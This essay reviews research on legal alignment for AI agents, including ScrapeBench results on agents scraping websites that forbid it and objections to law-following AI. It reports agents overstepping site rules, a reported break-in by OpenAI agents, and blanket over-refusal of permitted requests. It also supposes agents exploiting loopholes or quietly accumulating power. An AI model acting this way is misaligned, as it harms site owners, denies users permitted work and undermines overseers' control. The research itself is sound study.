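*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes law-following AI part of a wider program. Its 17 authors are lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers, including O'Keefe, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Rishi Bommasani. They object that companies now choose, with little public input, the values their models follow. Legislatures make laws in public, at least in a working democracy, and courts test those laws in real disputes.

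Proponents of legal alignment suggest using the law in three ways. One is to align AI with the content of the law, as law-following AI does. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act offer some support for this, because both refer to the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A developer who adopted this approach would have to decide whose laws apply, which areas of law to cover, how to interpret them, and how much assurance of compliance is enough.

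Developers can also borrow the methods lawyers use to interpret rules. Suppose a company instructs its model to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out from public information who runs an anonymous account. Read literally, the instruction may not forbid this, since every piece of information is public. A judge would look at similar past cases and ask what the instruction was for, and a developer could train a model to do the same. Kolt and his co-authors cite an experiment that applied lawyers' rules of interpretation to the written principles Anthropic uses in training. Borrowing these methods may be the paper's most useful idea, because they would help with any written rule, legal or not. But judges have long disagreed about how much weight to give a rule's purpose, so a developer would have to take a side.

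The remaining use of law is as a model for the relationship between an AI and the people it acts for. Agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, limits what an agent may do and sometimes requires the agent to ask for instructions. Fiduciary duty requires an adviser to put the client's interests first. If the building company had authorized its AI agent to spend up to $5,000 on the bid, the agent would have to ask before paying the $200,000 fee. The agent could then not make the payment on its own, and nobody would need to decide what counts as bribery, but a corrupt manager would still approve it.

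Kolt and his co-authors describe legal alignment as a lower bound for good behavior and say it doesn't replace regulation of the companies.

### Whether agents obey the rules they read

The most detailed experiment concerns a minor matter, website rules against scraping, which is the automatic collection of a site's content. Many websites forbid it in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a small file of instructions for automated visitors. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) collected the rules of 1,895 heavily visited English-language sites, of which 1,626 forbade scraping and 269 didn't. Two of the three researchers are legal professionals and helped develop the method for labeling the sites. A language model applied the labels, which matched the researchers' own reading of a 15% sample about 98% of the time.

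The researchers tested two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Max, and four from American companies: Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each had a tool for fetching web pages and received eight versions of a request to scrape a site's landing page. Given the plain request, five of the six almost never refrained from scraping a site that forbade it, and Grok refrained 11% of the time.

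Giving the models links to the rules helped little. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, but still scraped 86% of the sites that forbade it. Most models complied much more often when the researchers pasted the full rules into the request, but Qwen3 Max still complied only 3% of the time.

An agent that refused everything would have a perfect compliance rate, so the researchers also counted refusals on sites that had no ban. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two rates, a rough measure of whether the agent could tell the sites apart.

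| Who decided, and on what request | Held back where scraping was forbidden | Held back where it wasn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to comply with the rules | 40.1% | 16.4% | 24 points |
| Claude, rules pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75 points |
| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1 point |
| Gemini, told to comply with the rules | 26.8% | 12.6% | 14 points |
| Gemini, rules pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 74 points |
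| Gemini, told to ignore the rules | 41.6% | 27.7% | 14 points |
| People, plain request | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10 points |
| People, strong legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19 points |

Claude's result of 99.7% is close to the worst, although it looks like the best. When told to ignore the rules, it refused almost every request, and the researchers found that its answers were blanket refusals with no reasoning about the particular site. The other four models mostly scraped when told to.

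The human figures come from 180 people recruited online, who each decided whether to scrape 15 sites. The abstract calls their compliance comparable to the agents', but that is true only for the strong warning. Given a plain request, people refrained from scraping about half the time, while most agents almost never did. People were also poor at telling the sites apart.

The researchers then sampled 1,260 violations. The agent had given a reason in 535 of them, and in 70% of those it had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. An agent that does this will miss the ban on 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, which state it only in their terms. Under 1% of the stated reasons were that the terms weren't binding. The researchers conclude that agents mostly misread rules and seldom reject them. This may be right, but the agent gave no reason in more than half of the sampled violations,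 and a model's stated reason isn't always what produced its behavior.

Not every violation is necessarily lawbreaking. American courts often decline to enforce website terms that a visitor never saw or accepted, so some of these agents probably broke no contract. An agent that scrapes a newspaper's website might also still refuse to commit a more serious offense, such as bribing an official.

Other researchers have tested more serious rules with less realistic tasks. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless requests and checks whether they break EU law while carrying them out. It examines the values an agent enters when it uses a tool, so the results are easy to verify. But it covers only single steps and would miss a violation that builds up over several. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test in which finishing the task conflicts with the rules, and follows the agent's whole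 course of action. An agent can deliver a correct report after reading files it had no permission to open, and the report alone wouldn't reveal the violation. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) says existing tests don't systematically measure whether agents obey the law in real use. This slightly understates what *EU-Agent-Bench* measures, but the field is clearly new.

Evidence on whether models apply legal standards consistently is thinner. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a comparison of how models and people judge negligence. When human jurors decide whether someone should have taken a precaution, they give more weight to how common it is than to its cost and effectiveness, and the models did too. In replications, models matched people in many cases and differed in others, and the results sometimes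 varied by model. Two companies using different models could therefore get different answers about the same conduct.

### The objections

A $200,000 payment to an official's brother is clearly bribery, but dinner and football tickets may be harder to classify. Kolt and colleagues argue that every rule in ordinary language is vague in some cases, including the rules companies already give their models, and that the law at least has precedents and methods for dealing with this. That is a good argument for choosing law over other rules, but an AI agent has to decide doubtful cases at once, while a court can take months.

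When few requests are illegal, even a low rate of mistaken refusals can make most refusals wrong. Suppose 1 in 100 requests is illegal, and an agent refuses 95% of the illegal requests and, by mistake, 5% of the lawful ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 95 illegal ones and 495 lawful ones. About five in six refusals are then wrong, and customers would soon want an agent that is less strict about the law.

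Laws also differ between countries. American law on bribing foreign officials makes an exception for small payments that speed up routine work, such as issuing a permit, but British law doesn't. Kolt and his co-authors list possible laws for an agent to follow, including those of the place where it operates, where its servers are, or where the developer, the user or the affected people are. Lawyers already have rules for choosing between legal systems, and an agent could use location data and look up local law. An agent could also obey the strictest law that might apply. That works for bribes, but for speech it would let the most repressive government decide what agents everywhere may write.

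Some laws are unjust, and Kolt and his co-authors say a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They find cases such as an unfair tax law harder, because a system that chose which laws to obey could itself undermine the rule of law. They mention using international human rights as a check on domestic law. This helps with the worst cases, but somebody still has to decide when a law violates those rights. O'Keefe's proposal partly avoids the problem of unjust laws because it mainly requires agents to refuse illegal acts, and refusing to act usually does less harm than enforcing an unjust law. But a government could staff its offices with agents that carry out every lawful order, without the reluctance that human officials sometimes show when a law is unjust.

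The law also leaves gaps. An AI system that slowly bought up companies, hired lobbyists and made itself indispensable might never do anything illegal, and a clever system could look for loopholes. This is why Kolt and his co-authors speak of a lower bound. They hope that training AI systems in accepted legal reasoning would lead the systems to respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. That hope is reasonable, though human lawyers have the same training and still exploit loopholes.

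Legislators wrote almost all of these laws for people. Many crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, and whether software can intend anything is controversial. People also expect imperfect enforcement. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit would keep to it even with a dying passenger on board. Similarly, software that enforced every clause of European privacy law would apply rules that regulators rarely do. O'Keefe and his co-authors don't ask for perfect obedience, but nobody has worked out how much disobedience to allow, or for which laws.

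The most serious objection is that developers don't know how to guarantee that a trained model will follow any rule. The workshop proceedings describe intent alignment itself as an unsolved technical problem, and a developer that can't make an agent reliably do what its user wants can't make it reliably obey a statute either. OpenAI's published rules already required its models to comply with applicable law when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Publishing the rule was evidently not enough to prevent this, though it isn't clear how thoroughly the company had trained those agents on it.

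Henry Thompson, the economist and former LawAI fellow, offers a partial answer. In his simple model, ordinary constraints such as budgets and government sanctions lead misaligned agents to behave normally despite their strange goals, so institutions can partly make up for failures in training. But an agent that behaves well because of sanctions resembles the henchman, and would stop behaving well when it expected to escape punishment.

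### What the 2025 workshop could settle

More than 40 scholars, mostly from law and computer science, discussed the proposal at a workshop at the University of Cambridge in August 2025. The proceedings contain more open questions than answers, and the lawyers made the most progress on questions about legal institutions.

They largely agreed, for example, that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. Immunity and pardons weaken the threats of prison, disgrace and lawsuits, but an official may still fear them, whereas an agent by default does not. They disagreed about private companies. Some thought courts could adapt the rules that make employers pay for their employees' wrongs. Skeptics pointed to cybersecurity, where insurers don't seem to have made their customers much safer, which is a discouraging precedent for Gabriel Weil's plan.

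Lawyers also criticized the idea of treating AI agents as legal actors. Some participants worried that it would draw attention away from developers. Others thought duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might require giving it a lawyer, an appeal and the usual defenses. The proceedings concede the second point but suggest that agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons, a matter that legal drafters could settle without engineers.

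In a vote on intention, the participants split evenly on whether a person's mental state is what she actually experiences or whatever best explains her behavior. For AI systems, most preferred the second view, which courts could apply without knowing whether a machine experiences anything. An engineer would still have to supply a record of what the system did and run the system again in similar situations to test the explanation.

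Some problems needed both lawyers and AI researchers from the start. An agent might learn from its training data that men commit more violent crimes, then refuse a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. A lawyer would recognize possible discrimination even though nobody had instructed the agent to discriminate. To find out whether an agent does this, researchers would have to send it thousands of matched requests that differ only in the user's sex.

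Neither lawyers nor engineers had a method for making AI agents follow the law in warfare. Military lawyers weigh expected harm to civilians against "military advantage", which is hard to calculate, and many governments consider it largely impossible to define when a civilian becomes a lawful target. Lawyers can't state these standards precisely enough for engineers to program them. An agent that held fire whenever it was in doubt could leave allied soldiers undefended.

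The participants could say little about how to prove that a given agent follows the law. Models' knowledge of law has improved quickly, from GPT-3.5, which earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, to OpenAI's o3, which earned several A+ grades in 2025. But GPT-5.2, a later model than either, scraped most of the sites whose bans on scraping it had just opened. A test of whether an agent follows the law has to resemble real work, stay out of the training data and be hard for developers to tune their models to pass. Legal texts are less reliable material for such tests than they look, because judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions and even the largest law firms file briefs with errors.
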